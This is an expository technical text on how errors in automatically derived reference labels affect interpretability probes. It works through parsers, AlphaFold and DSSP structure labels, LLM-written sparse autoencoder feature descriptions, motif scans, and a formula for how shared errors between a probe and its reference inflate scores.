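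### Parsers, aligners and chess engines

Probing studies of sentences often use automatic parses because treebanks contain too few examples. In *What You Can Cram into a Single Vector* (2018), Alexis Conneau and colleagues ran a parser on sentences from books and used the resulting trees to derive labels such as tree depth. A single wrong attachment can change that depth. If the parser tends to attach a certain kind of phrase too high, the depth labels for sentences with such phrases will tend to be too small, and a probe can learn this bias.

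Speech networks process sound in frames lasting a few hundredths of a second or less, and a probe for phonemes (the sounds that make up words) needs a label for each frame. Researchers get these labels by forced alignment. The aligner uses a pronunciation dictionary to convert a recording's transcript into phonemes, then finds where each phoneme most likely starts and ends in the recording. Grzegorz Chrupała, Bertrand Higy and Afra Alishahi used such alignments in *Analyzing Analytical Methods* (2020) to probe networks trained on spoken language.

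Most alignment errors occur at phoneme boundaries. If phonemes last 80 milliseconds on average and the aligner misplaces each boundary by 10 milliseconds, 12.5% of the recording is labelled with a neighbouring phoneme. The dictionary also causes errors, because the aligner has to place a sound that the dictionary lists even when the speaker drops it. A probe that correctly identifies what the speaker said is then marked wrong.

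Chess engines supply labels for properties that have no agreed measure. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (Thomas McGrath and colleagues, 2022) probed a network that had learned chess by playing against itself. Some of the targets were scores from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, for properties such as king safety. Programmers wrote the formula behind such a score, so the label is exact for "Stockfish's king-safety score" but only an informed estimate of how safe the king really is. AlphaZero is famous for beating Stockfish, so where the two differ, Stockfish's score may well be the wrong one. The network could then score worse on the probe because it evaluates a position better than Stockfish does.

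### Descriptions written by language models

A parser or depth estimator produces one kind of label, but a language model can describe whatever an SAE feature seems to respond to, which is useful when no database has a matching category. In *InterPLM*, Swiss-Prot's annotations account for fewer than 20% of the features, so Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe a random sample of 1,200.

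For each feature, Simon and Zou gave Claude a table of about 40 proteins, chosen to range from no activation to the strongest. The table listed each protein's Swiss-Prot information, its highest activation and the amino acids where the feature was active. Claude wrote a description of the feature and a one-sentence summary. To test the description, Simon and Zou gave Claude the Swiss-Prot information for new proteins, without the activations, and had it use the description to predict how strongly each protein would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and measured activations was 0.72.

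A description that fitted only the first 40 proteins would have failed on the new ones. At the median, the predictions account for about half of the variance in activation. But the test doesn't establish that a description is biologically correct, because Claude had Swiss-Prot's text both when it wrote the description and when it made the predictions. If Swiss-Prot gave a whole protein family the wrong function, Claude could describe the feature by that function and still predict the activations well, because the new entries would contain the same error.

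The correlation also uses each protein's highest activation, so a description could name the wrong part of the protein and still score well. Simon and Zou chose test proteins that span every level of activation, with more at zero and near the maximum than in between. If a feature responds to few proteins, most proteins in a random sample would not activate it, and a slightly too broad description would produce many more false alarms.

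How well a description predicted a feature's activations correlated only weakly (0.11) with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot label. Simon and Zou take this to mean that Claude can describe features that the labels don't cover. That is plausible, since Swiss-Prot entries contain much text besides the labels, but the descriptions still seem to depend on what the entries record. One feature responds to a shape called a hexapeptide beta helix, which occurs in proteins with many functions and isn't annotated in Swiss-Prot. Claude's predictions were less accurate for this feature than for two features tied to known motifs.

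In May 2026, the research organisation Biohub announced the release of ESMC, a protein language model, along with SAEs trained on it (Biohub, 2026). One of these SAEs has 16,384 features, all with written descriptions. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* attributes the descriptions to an automated pipeline of AI agents that maps features onto known biology from protein databases. The model card, Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, calls them "agent-generated" and reports no test of their accuracy.

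Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, identify the labeller as a multi-agent system built on OpenAI's GPT-5. They date the release to January 2026, four months before Biohub's announcement, so users of the descriptions should record which version they downloaded.

Hu and colleagues tested the features on 4,868 microbial enzymes from Swiss-Prot. A linear probe given only the identities of a protein's 64 most active features assigned 78.9% of the test enzymes to the correct one of 161 subclasses. BLASTp, a search program that finds similar sequences, reached 80.5% by copying the label of a similar enzyme in the training set. Swiss-Prot's curators also copy many labels between similar proteins, which helps any method that relies on similarity. In a stricter test, Hu and colleagues held out whole subclasses, and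 the probes had to predict only the broad class. The feature probe was right 47.7% of the time and a probe on three-letter fragments of the sequence 26.6%, so the features capture more than simple sequence overlap.

These figures don't depend on GPT-5's descriptions, because the probe uses only the activations. To check the descriptions, Hu and colleagues found the features most informative about each broad class and looked at whether the text made sense. For hydrolases, enzymes that use water to split molecules, the top feature's description mentions the arrangement of amino acids that many of them use to do so. Hu and colleagues call this "face validity", a fair term for a check on a handful of the 16,384 features.

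The check also provides only weak support for the description. The feature's mutual information with the hydrolase class is 0.025. Hydrolases make up 1,100 of the 4,868 enzymes, so the feature removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. The description could still be correct, since it names a structure that only some hydrolases have, but many other descriptions would also fit a feature so weakly associated with the class.

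In Kim and Nam (2026), *SAE-RNA*, the labels and the check on them are even closer to each other. GPT-5 described the SAE features of RiNALMo, an RNA language model, from prompts that already contained structural annotations for the active stretches, such as whether a stretch lies in a stem, where two strands pair up, or in a loop. One feature received the label "stem helix" because about 55% of its activity was in stems. A feature that was active at random would come close to that figure if half of all positions in the dataset lie in stems.

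Kim and Nam cross-checked the labels for the main motifs against structural mappings that appear to come from the same annotations, so agreement mostly shows that GPT-5 summarised its prompt correctly. Kim and Nam note that the interpretations depend strongly on annotation quality and present the method as exploratory.

A better test would run new inputs through the network. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that proposes an explanation for an SAE feature, writes examples that should and shouldn't activate it, and checks what happens. It also changes the feature's activation to see how the network's output responds. For a protein feature, the agent could write sequences with and without the described motif, so the result would no longer depend on a database's records of existing proteins. Showing that the motif does what the description claims would still require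 a laboratory assay. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so testing all 16,384 ESMC descriptions at the same rates would cost about $6,400 to $28,000.

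## Labels derived from predicted protein structures

Most proteins in Swiss-Prot have no labels for helices and strands, but researchers can derive these labels from predicted structures. According to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, most Swiss-Prot proteins have a structure predicted by AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Nearly every amino acid can be labeled this way, but each label depends on several programs, and each program can introduce errors.

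### From sequence to label

AlphaFold 2 starts from an alignment, a table that lines up the protein's sequence with those of its relatives. It can also use known structures of similar proteins as templates. *VHH Structural Modelling Approaches* describes how one part of the network combines this information and another outputs the coordinates of the atoms. Predictions are less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, because their alignments contain few sequences. AlphaFold usually predicts one chain on its own in one shape, although many proteins change shape when they bind another molecule.

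A second program turns the coordinates into labels. The standard choice, DSSP, uses the atoms and the bonds between them to sort amino acids into eight categories, including three kinds of helix. *ProB-Site* notes that DSSP may leave a few amino acids without a category. An alternative, STRIDE, also uses the angles of the protein's backbone. The two programs usually give the same labels in the middle of a helix but can differ at its ends. If STRIDE marks 12 amino acids as a helix and DSSP marks only the middle 10, a probe that matches STRIDE exactly has a precision of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.91 against DSSP.

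Researchers then tend to merge the eight categories into three or four, but not always in the same way. DSSP's code B stands for an isolated bridge, a single pair of amino acids bonded as they would be in a sheet. *Structural Variability of Pfam Domains Based on Alphafold2 Predictions*, which uses STRIDE, counts B as sheet. *DichroIDP*, which uses DSSP, describes B as a "bend" (DSSP's code S) and counts it as disordered. A probe for sheets would get different scores under these two conventions even if the coordinates were perfect.

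Contact labels depend on a distance cut-off. A common rule counts two amino acids as in contact if their alpha carbons, the central atoms of the backbone, are less than 8 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). An error of half an ångström can change a pair's distance from 7.8 to 8.3 ångströms and flip its label. Continuous measures such as curvature have no cut-off, so a small error in the coordinates changes them only slightly.

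### Confidence scores

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence value from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how closely the distances between that amino acid and its surroundings would match an experimental structure. Values above 90 indicate very high confidence, and values below 50 often mean that the region is disordered, with no fixed shape. Many researchers discard amino acids with values below 70.

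The same network produces both pLDDT and the coordinates, so a wrong structure can still have a high pLDDT. pLDDT also estimates only local accuracy. Two halves of a protein can both have a high pLDDT even if AlphaFold places them at the wrong angle to each other. Most helix labels would then still be correct, but some contact labels between the halves would be wrong.

A cut-off removes many bad labels, but it also changes which proteins the probe is scored on. The proteins that remain tend to have stable shapes and many known relatives, and a protein language model probably does well on them too. Treating discarded amino acids as "not a helix", instead of leaving them out, creates false negatives like those from gaps in a database.

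Keeping disordered regions causes a different problem. AlphaFold still outputs coordinates for their atoms, often as long, loose loops, and DSSP assigns labels to these loops. *DichroIDP* averages the DSSP results of five AlphaFold models for each disordered protein. This gives an estimate of how much helix the protein contains, but a probe needs a label for each amino acid, and an amino acid in a disordered region may have no single correct label.

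### Predicting SAE features from shape

Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, used AlphaFold structures to interpret SAE features in ESM-2 8M, the network that Simon and Zou studied. They trained an SAE with 10,240 features on each of three layers. They reduced each AlphaFold structure to its alpha carbons, one per amino acid, which trace the path of the backbone.

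For each amino acid, they computed 44 descriptors, mostly from a window of 21 amino acids centred on it. These include the backbone's curvature, twist and flatness, and the number of amino acids outside the window that lie within 8 or 12 ångströms. To compute curvature, they took the direction of the chain at each position *i* as a vector Tᵢ of length one, pointing from the previous alpha carbon to the next, and calculated

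κᵢ = ‖Tᵢ₋₁ × Tᵢ‖

κ is the sine of the angle by which the chain turns between neighbouring positions. In an ideal alpha helix the angle is about 79 degrees, so κ is about 0.98, while in a nearly straight strand κ is close to zero. Five of the 44 descriptors each give the share of amino acids in the window that are of a certain kind, such as charged or aromatic, and do not depend on AlphaFold.

Setlur and colleagues reversed the usual direction of probing by training a model for each SAE feature to predict, from the 44 descriptors, where the feature is active. The model sums the outputs of 80 small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. A feature counted as active at an amino acid if its activation there was in the top fifth of its nonzero values. AlphaFold's errors therefore affect the model's inputs, while the labels come from ESM-2.

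They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly the average precision as the cut-off is lowered to find more of the active amino acids. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores the fraction of amino acids on which the feature is active, which is about 0.01 for a typical feature.

### Significant features and predictable features

Setlur and colleagues tested for significance by shuffling the active labels within each protein 100 times and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones, correcting for the number of features tested. At layer 4, 92.79% of features passed. Of those, only 6.05% had a PR-AUC above 0.6 on 10,000 held-out proteins, or about 575 of the layer's 10,240 features. The last three columns of the table are shares of the features that passed.

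| Layer | Passed the test | PR-AUC below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.38% | 95.15% | 3.27% | 1.58% |
| 4 | 92.79% | 81.72% | 12.24% | 6.05% |
| 6 | 94.49% | 91.86% | 6.51% | 1.63% |

The two figures differ so much because the test shows only whether shape predicts a feature's activity better than chance. With many proteins per feature, a PR-AUC of 0.03 can be clearly above chance even though most of the amino acids the model ranks highly are inactive. Setlur and colleagues make this point and focus on features above 0.3, about 30 times the chance level. The choice of measure also changes the comparison between layers. Layer 6 has slightly more significant features than layer 4, but only about a quarter as many with a PR-AUC above 0.6.

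The test may also be too easy to pass. Features are often active on several neighbouring amino acids, and the shape of the backbone changes gradually along the chain. Shuffling amino acids one by one breaks up these runs, so the shuffled scores probably vary less than the scores of an unrelated feature would. Shifting each protein's activation pattern along the chain would keep the runs intact. Setlur and colleagues did check whether reusing one trained model for every shuffle affected the result. At layer 4, retraining the model for each shuffle reduced the number of significant features by only about 0.3%.

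The sequence determines both the shape and the activations, so a high PR-AUC does not show that a feature responds to shape. If a feature responds to a sequence motif that always folds into a tight turn, the turn will predict the feature very well. Sequence motifs alone gave significant predictions for 77.56% of layer-4 features. Setlur and colleagues found that, for features that scored above 0.3, the models relied mostly on shape and very little on the five amino acid shares. Simple composition is therefore unlikely to explain the scores, but shape could still be predictive only because it occurs with a motif. It would help to know how much the shape descriptors improve a model that already has the motif.

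Shape can still reveal differences that database labels miss. Four layer-4 features match the same InterPro label, for a domain found in certain enzymes, but they are active on different parts of the domain. One responds to the middle of a group of helices and another to the segments that connect two such groups. The label covers the whole domain, so it can't distinguish the features.

Setlur and colleagues give the median pLDDT of Swiss-Prot structures as 91.35, so at least half of the predictions are very confident. They don't mention a confidence cut-off, so the less confident predictions apparently stayed in. If a feature responds to disordered regions, the descriptors would predict it well, because AlphaFold tends to model these regions as extended loops with few contacts. A researcher might then label the feature "extended backbone", although the real protein has no fixed shape in those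 regions.

### The check against crystal structures

Setlur and colleagues acknowledge "potential circularity" in using AlphaFold's predicted structures to interpret ESM-2. As *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research* explains, AlphaFold relies on coevolution between positions in related proteins, which ESM-2 also learns, so both could be wrong about the same protein. To test whether this affected their results, Setlur and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven proteins with crystal structures. The distance column gives the typical distance between matching atoms in the two structures (the root mean square deviation), in ångströms.

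| Protein | Distance | Active amino acids | PR-AUC, AlphaFold | PR-AUC, crystal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P75804 | 0.13 | 182 | 0.974 | 0.965 |
| Q46927 | 0.43 | 17 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| P0AC98 | 0.30 | 16 | 0.725 | 0.694 |
| Q47208 | 0.44 | 50 | 0.492 | 0.500 |
| P0ADR8 | 1.51 | 28 | 0.488 | 0.516 |
| P0ABE5 | 0.44 | 39 | 0.987 | 0.960 |
| Q46901 | 4.96 | 12 | 0.302 | 0.283 |

The scores never differ by more than 0.031, and Setlur and colleagues conclude that using AlphaFold structures is not driving their results. But for five of the seven proteins, the two structures are less than half an ångström apart, which is small compared with the 3.8 ångströms between neighbouring alpha carbons. The descriptors must therefore be almost the same, so the scores could hardly have differed. These five cases show that AlphaFold predicted the proteins correctly and that its small inaccuracies don't matter,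 but they don't show what happens where it is wrong.

Q46901, the protein with the largest distance (4.96 ångströms), could be more informative, but its PR-AUC is low and is computed from only 12 active amino acids. The distance may also overstate the difference in local shape. If two rigid parts of the protein sit at a different angle in the crystal than in the prediction, the overall distance is large even though most 21-amino-acid windows have the same shape.

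AlphaFold may also have learned from some of these structures. *Crystal structure of the soluble Aldose sugar dehydrogenase (Asd) from Escherichia coli* (Southall, Doel and colleagues, 2006) provided the structure used for P75804. That structure became public in August 2006, long before DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on public structures. The close match for this protein is therefore weak evidence that AlphaFold would do as well on an unfamiliar one. The PR-AUC of 0.974 is also less impressive given that a random ranking would score about 0.5. The weight of the crystallised protein implies a chain of roughly 360 amino acids, so the feature is active on about half of them.

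The structure used for P0ADR8 is newer. PDBj's *Crystal structure of the Escherichia coli nucleosidase PpnN (partial alarmone form)* (2025) gives its first release as November 2025, so AlphaFold 2 can't have trained on it. But Proteopedia's *Crystal structure of the Escherichia coli nucleosidase PpnN (pppGpp-form)* describes another structure of the same protein, bound to a signalling molecule, and AlphaFold could have learned the shape from an entry like that one. Setlur and colleagues don't report which of the seven structures were public before AlphaFold's training.

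A stronger check would use many proteins whose experimental structures became public only after AlphaFold was trained and that have no close relatives among the older structures. It would focus on places where a feature is active and AlphaFold's predicted local shape clearly differs from the experimental one. If the feature's activity followed the experimental shape there, errors shared by ESM-2 and AlphaFold could not explain the match. If it followed the predicted shape, the two models would probably share an error. The experiment and the prediction would also need to show the protein in the same state, because a protein can change shape when it binds another molecule.

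Such a check matters most for proteins unlike any that biologists have characterised. Setlur and colleagues applied their layer-4 models to proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples. For 376 features, the median PR-AUC on these proteins was above 0.5, which suggests the link between shape and activity extends beyond Swiss-Prot. They caution that AlphaFold's confidence is lower for these proteins, and the check on crystal structures does not cover them.

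### Removing features from ESM-2

Setlur and colleagues also tested whether the features affect ESM-2's structural predictions. ESM-2 8M doesn't output a full structure, but it predicts which pairs of amino acids touch. They reduced the activation of one layer-4 feature to zero in 11 steps, in the 20 proteins that activated it most. The descriptor that best predicted this feature was the average separation along the chain between amino acids that are close together in space. As they reduced the feature, this average changed steadily in ESM-2's predicted contacts.

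The direction of one effect is unclear. Setlur and colleagues write in the text that removing the feature made contacts between amino acids 13 to 48 positions apart less likely, but in the figure caption they write that contacts 25 to 48 positions apart became more likely.

In a larger test of 200 features across 947 proteins, they set features to zero and compared the resulting changes with those from zeroing control features that were active about as rarely. Many of the chosen features changed the relevant descriptor more than the controls did. This is good evidence that ESM-2 uses the features when it predicts contacts, which a high PR-AUC can't establish. AlphaFold's descriptors guided the choice of what to measure, but the outcome comes from ESM-2 alone.

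For the same reason, the test can't show that the contacts exist in the real protein. If ESM-2 wrongly predicted a contact because of a feature, removing the feature would weaken that prediction, and this would count as a success. Parsan and colleagues studied the larger version of ESM-2 that ESMFold is built on, so they could observe how changing features affected a full predicted structure. A structure from ESMFold would also need to be compared with experiments.

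### Helices and sheets in Evo 2

Researchers have also used AlphaFold's structures to interpret Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences from all domains of life. The preprint appeared in February 2025 (Arc Institute, *Evo 2*, 2026), and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed article in March 2026. DNA encodes proteins, with three bases for each amino acid, so a DNA model could learn something about protein structure without training on protein sequences.

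In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of Evo 2. They ran DSSP on AlphaFold structures of *E. coli* proteins. For each protein-coding sequence, they calculated the correlation between each feature's activations and the DSSP labels. They chose the feature with the highest average correlation with helices and the one with the highest average correlation with sheets.

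To display these features, they predicted the structures of two complexes with AlphaFold 3, a later version that can also predict complexes of several molecules, and coloured them by the features' activations. One complex is the protein EF-Tu with a transfer RNA, and the other is two parts of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Before colouring the proteins, they averaged the activations over the three bases for each amino acid, smoothed them along the chain and capped them at 0.2. Smoothing and capping make the pattern easier to see but hide gaps and differences in strength. The pictures illustrate the features but don't measure how well they match the structures.

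Brixi and colleagues report one quantitative comparison, each feature's average activation on each type of structure across *E. coli*'s protein-coding sequences. They don't give the correlations they used to choose the features. They also don't give precision, recall or F1 for helices and sheets, although they do for features that mark parts of human genes. Average activation can't replace these measures, because features with the same average can differ in recall. A feature with an activation of 1 on a tenth of helix positions and 0 on the rest has the same average as one with an activation of 0.1 on all of them, but the first feature's recall is only 0.1.

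The comparison also uses the same *E. coli* sequences that Brixi and colleagues used to choose the features. Chance is unlikely to produce a consistent correlation over thousands of genes, but a feature could match helices in *E. coli* for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. For example, it might respond to the codons (groups of three bases) that *E. coli* uses most often for amino acids common in helices. A feature can work better in some genomes than in others, as *LAMBDA* reports for Evo 2's feature for viral DNA in bacterial genomes.

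The labels are probably a smaller problem here than the missing scores. AlphaFold predicts most *E. coli* proteins well, and small errors in the coordinates usually don't change broad categories such as helix and sheet. Experimental structures of *E. coli*'s RNA polymerase exist, so Brixi and colleagues could have coloured one of those instead of a prediction. The SAE is available from Hugging Face's *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed* page, so other researchers could still score both features against experimental structures from several species.

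The preprint's abstract states that Evo 2 "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features", including protein structural elements. The *Nature* article, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), states that it "learns representations associated with biological features". The later wording fits the evidence for helices and sheets better, because Brixi and colleagues measured an association with AlphaFold-derived labels.

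## How circularity arises and how it inflates scores

If AlphaFold and ESM-2 share an error, a probe on ESM-2 can match a wrong AlphaFold-derived label, and the mistake counts as a correct prediction. How much this raises the score depends on how many labels are wrong and how many of those errors the probe repeats.

### The shared-error formula

For a yes-or-no property, let *p* be the share of inputs on which the probe is wrong, *e* the share on which the reference is wrong, and *j* the share on which both are wrong. Both are right on a share of 1 − p − e + j, because subtracting *p* and *e* removes the joint errors twice. They also agree when both are wrong, so adding that share gives

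agreement = 1 − p − e + 2j

If the errors are independent, *j* equals *pe*, and this becomes the formula given earlier for independent label errors. Suppose the probe and the reference are each wrong on 10% of inputs, so the probe's true accuracy is 0.90. With independent errors, both are wrong on 1% of inputs and the probe's score is 0.82. If both are wrong on 8% of inputs, the score is 0.96.

Subtracting the true accuracy, 1 − p, from the score leaves

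score − true accuracy = 2j − e = e(2s − 1)

where *s* = j/e is the share of the reference's errors that the probe repeats. The score is therefore too high exactly when the probe repeats more than half of the reference's errors. If it repeats 30% of them, the score in this example is 0.86, which is higher than independent errors would give but still below the true accuracy. With more than two classes, joint errors count as agreement only when the wrong answers match, so the score is too high when j(1 + q) exceeds *e*, where *q* is the share of joint errors with matching answers.

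A similar threshold applies to quantities such as depth. If the probe's errors and the reference's errors both average zero, have the same variance σ² and have correlation *r*, the measured mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − r). This is smaller than the probe's true mean squared error, σ², when *r* is above one half.

A probe trained on the reference's labels can learn any errors that the activations predict, such as the tagger's mistakes with plural nouns. How many of these errors it can learn depends partly on how the reference is related to the probed model.

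### References built from the probed network

ESMFold predicts a structure by passing ESM-2's activations through a second network, the folding trunk. If ESMFold's labels were used to probe ESM-2, they would therefore have been computed from the activations under study. If the probe received all the activations that ESMFold uses, H(R | *h*) would be zero, because those activations determine every label, including the wrong ones. A large enough probe could then score 100% no matter how many of the structures were wrong.

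A linear probe on ESM-2 could easily repeat an error that is already present in ESM-2's activations, but it might be unable to repeat one that arises later, when the trunk computes which amino acids touch. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) reports that the trunk's representation of single amino acids preserves what the language model encodes about the sequence, while its representation of pairs is 91% geometric. Adding the trunk's features to the language model's embedding raised the AUROC for relations between amino acids by up to 0.32.

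ESMFold makes enough errors for this to matter. *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) compared structure predictors by TM-score, which measures how well a predicted structure overlaps the true one and is 1 for a perfect match. ESMFold averaged 0.87 on 334 proteins from the FoldBench benchmark and 0.76 on 155 domains from a recent prediction contest. AlphaFold 3, which unlike ESMFold uses alignments of related sequences, averaged 0.94 and 0.86.

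Depth estimators can also be built from the image models being probed. Ke, Obukhov and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation*, made the depth estimator Marigold from Stable Diffusion. They kept the autoencoder frozen and trained only the denoising network further, on about 74,000 computer-rendered images with exact depth. Marigold performed well on several real datasets without training on any real depth maps. Its training labels were exact, so its remaining errors must have other causes, such as the difference between rendered and real scenes or what Stable Diffusion had already learned about pictures. If Marigold supplies the labels, a probe on Stable Diffusion could repeat errors that Marigold inherited from it. The connection is looser than the one between ESMFold and ESM-2, because the further training changed the denoising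 network's activations. Depth Anything, another depth estimator, similarly starts from the weights of the image model DINOv2.

These relationships make circular scores possible, but they don't show that anyone has published one. Ke and colleagues built Marigold to estimate depth, not to supply labels for probes.

In one documented case, a model's own predictions served as the reference for scoring its answers. Lu and colleagues trained RumiFold, a chat model built on the language model Qwen3-8B, to predict protein structures and answer questions about them. They computed the answers they counted as correct for structural questions from the structure RumiFold had predicted. On 144 questions about the distance between two amino acids, RumiFold's answers differed from the distances in its own predictions by 2.6 ångströms on average, with a correlation of 0.93.

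This use of a circular reference is legitimate because the property is the model's own prediction, so the labels are correct by definition. An earlier analysis had shown that some answers came straight from the input features. To guard against this shortcut, Lu and colleagues added noise to those features for a quarter of the structural questions late in that training stage and computed the answers from the degraded structure. The scores show that RumiFold can report what it predicted, but not that the distances are right for the real protein.

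When the property is a fact about a real protein or scene, a good score against a reference built from the probed network still shows that the labels can be decoded, though this is less informative than usual because the labels came from that network. The score can't show that the network tracks the property, because it would be just as high if the probe repeated the reference's errors. The network may still have learned the property unaided, since ESM-2 was trained without structures and Stable Diffusion without depth maps, but that claim also requires evidence that the network tracks the property.

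### References that the model trained on

A model can also learn a reference's errors in training. RumiFold trained on about 1.6 million protein structures, some from experiments and some from AlphaFold's database. Lu and colleagues kept an AlphaFold structure only if its overall confidence score (pLDDT) was at least 70, but an incorrect structure can still score that high. If a researcher probed RumiFold for helices with AlphaFold-derived labels, RumiFold could already have learned some of the errors in those labels. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested which parts of the network track contacts between amino acids, because they used the true structures of 24 held-out protein chains as the reference.

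Lu and colleagues' work on function labels is more exposed to circularity. They trained SAEs on RumiFold's internal representation of folded proteins, before and after fine-tuning the model to predict terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do. They then labelled the SAE features with Swiss-Prot annotations, which included Gene Ontology terms. They gave a feature a label only if it predicted the annotation on held-out proteins better than an untrained SAE of the same size.

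After fine-tuning, 13.7% of features received a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained SAE. This is good evidence that the features contain information about the annotations, but many of those annotations had been targets in fine-tuning. If Swiss-Prot assigns the wrong function to a protein family, a model trained on its labels tends to reproduce the error. Holding out proteins when labeling features doesn't prevent this if the model was trained on those proteins or their relatives.

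The version from before fine-tuning isn't a clean control either, because it appears to come from a model that had already completed RumiFold's general functional training. In that stage, about 94% of the 190,115 training proteins had function, Gene Ontology or enzyme-class annotations, and 26,450 had labelled active sites. The SAE from before fine-tuning had 13 features dedicated to particular kinds of active site, compared with 19 after fine-tuning and 7 in an SAE trained on the input features. Lu and colleagues write that most of these site features were present "before any Gene Ontology training", but the general functional training makes that doubtful.

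RumiFold-Struct, a version trained only to predict structures, provides a better test. Lu and colleagues measured how many of each test protein's ten nearest neighbours in the network's representation had the same broad function. The share was 37% for the input features, 54% for RumiFold-Struct and 69% after RumiFold-Struct was fine-tuned on Gene Ontology terms, compared with 4% by chance. Only the rise from 37% to 54% supports the claim that learning to fold also organises proteins by function, because the fine-tuning that produced the further rise to 69% used function labels.

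Training on one set of function labels doesn't necessarily raise scores on related ones. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Gene Ontology terms without training it on protein folding. Probes on this model did worse than probes on its input features in all 17 tests that used labels for individual amino acids, such as active sites.

When a model has been trained on the reference labels, the property is still decodable, but this mainly confirms that training worked. Showing that the model tracks the property requires test cases where the reference is known to be right and the model could not simply have remembered the answer. The claim that the model learned the property unaided fails because its training supplied the labels.

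### Different models that learned from the same data

AlphaFold's labels don't depend on ESM-2, but both networks rely on which positions change together in related proteins, and this pattern is sometimes misleading. For example, two positions might change together because they touch when two copies of the protein bind each other. A model given only one copy could mistake this for a contact within a single chain. If AlphaFold makes this mistake and a probe on ESM-2 learns to read the same pattern as a contact, the probe's prediction will match AlphaFold's label even though the positions don't touch within a single chain.

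AlphaFold also trained on experimental structures and ESM-2 did not, so AlphaFold may have learned to avoid some of these mistakes. The two models are most likely to share errors on proteins with few known relatives, where both have little evidence. Setlur and colleagues' check against seven crystal structures was too small to measure how often the models share errors.

AlphaFold's labels provide a better test of all three claims than ESMFold's. Decodability is more informative because AlphaFold computed the labels without using ESM-2's activations. A good score also supports the claim that ESM-2 tracks the property, at least for proteins on which AlphaFold is reliable. ESM-2 wasn't trained on structures or AlphaFold's predictions, so it may have learned about structure unaided, though, as usual, the probe may have learned some of this itself.

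### Labels computed from the input

A probe and its reference can share errors even if no second model is involved. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off by binding to DNA, usually at short sequences that follow a pattern called a motif. A motif scan looks for these sequences by giving each stretch of DNA a score:

S = Σᵢ log [fᵢ(xᵢ) / b(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the base at position *i* of the stretch, fᵢ is how often that base occurs there in known binding sites, and b is how often it occurs in DNA generally. The scan labels the stretch as a binding site if *S* is above a cut-off.

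Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, used labels of this kind to interpret HyenaDNA, a small network trained on the human genome. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on its third layer and compared the features with transcription factor binding sites on chromosome 14 from JASPAR, a database of motifs. To keep only reliable labels, they filtered the sites by how often the motif occurs and by p-value. A low p-value here means that random DNA would rarely match the motif so well. It doesn't show that the transcription factor binds there in a living cell, where it may be absent or other proteins may cover the DNA.

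Some features matched particular motifs with fairly high precision. Guan and colleagues conclude that even a small model captures "transcription factor binding specificity". But they don't report a comparison with binding experiments, so their evidence is about motifs rather than binding. Suppose a scan marks 1,000 stretches and the protein binds only 200 of them. A feature that matches exactly those 1,000 has a precision of 1.0 against the scan and 0.2 against actual binding.

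Decoding such labels is a weak result, because the input determines them completely. The motif score is a weighted sum over which base is at which position, so a linear probe on the raw DNA letters could reproduce every label without any network. HyenaDNA does have to combine information about neighbouring bases at one position before a single feature can respond to a motif. Testing a randomised copy of the network would show how much of this requires training, but Guan and colleagues don't report this control. It matters even more for their cytosine feature, because Simon and Zou's SAE features still matched individual amino acids in a network with shuffled weights.

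Whether a motif scan is a circular reference depends on the claim. If the claim is about which stretches of DNA match the motif, the scan's labels are correct by definition, as they were for the Othello board. If trained HyenaDNA also clearly outperformed a randomised copy, that would support the claims that it tracks motifs and learned them unaided, since JASPAR's labels weren't part of its training. But if the claim is about where the protein binds, the same result wouldn't show that the model tracks binding or learned to do so unaided, because the probe can match every label without any information about binding beyond the motif.

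### How often language models make the same mistakes

The best measurements of shared errors come from studies of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

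Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Two models on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. If one model's answers had been used as the reference labels for the other, the other would have scored nearly 100% despite being right at most about 78% of the time.

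Kim and colleagues' averages measure *q*, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. When *q* is 60%, a score is too high only if the model is wrong on at least 62.5% of the questions that the reference gets wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two quantities by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong.

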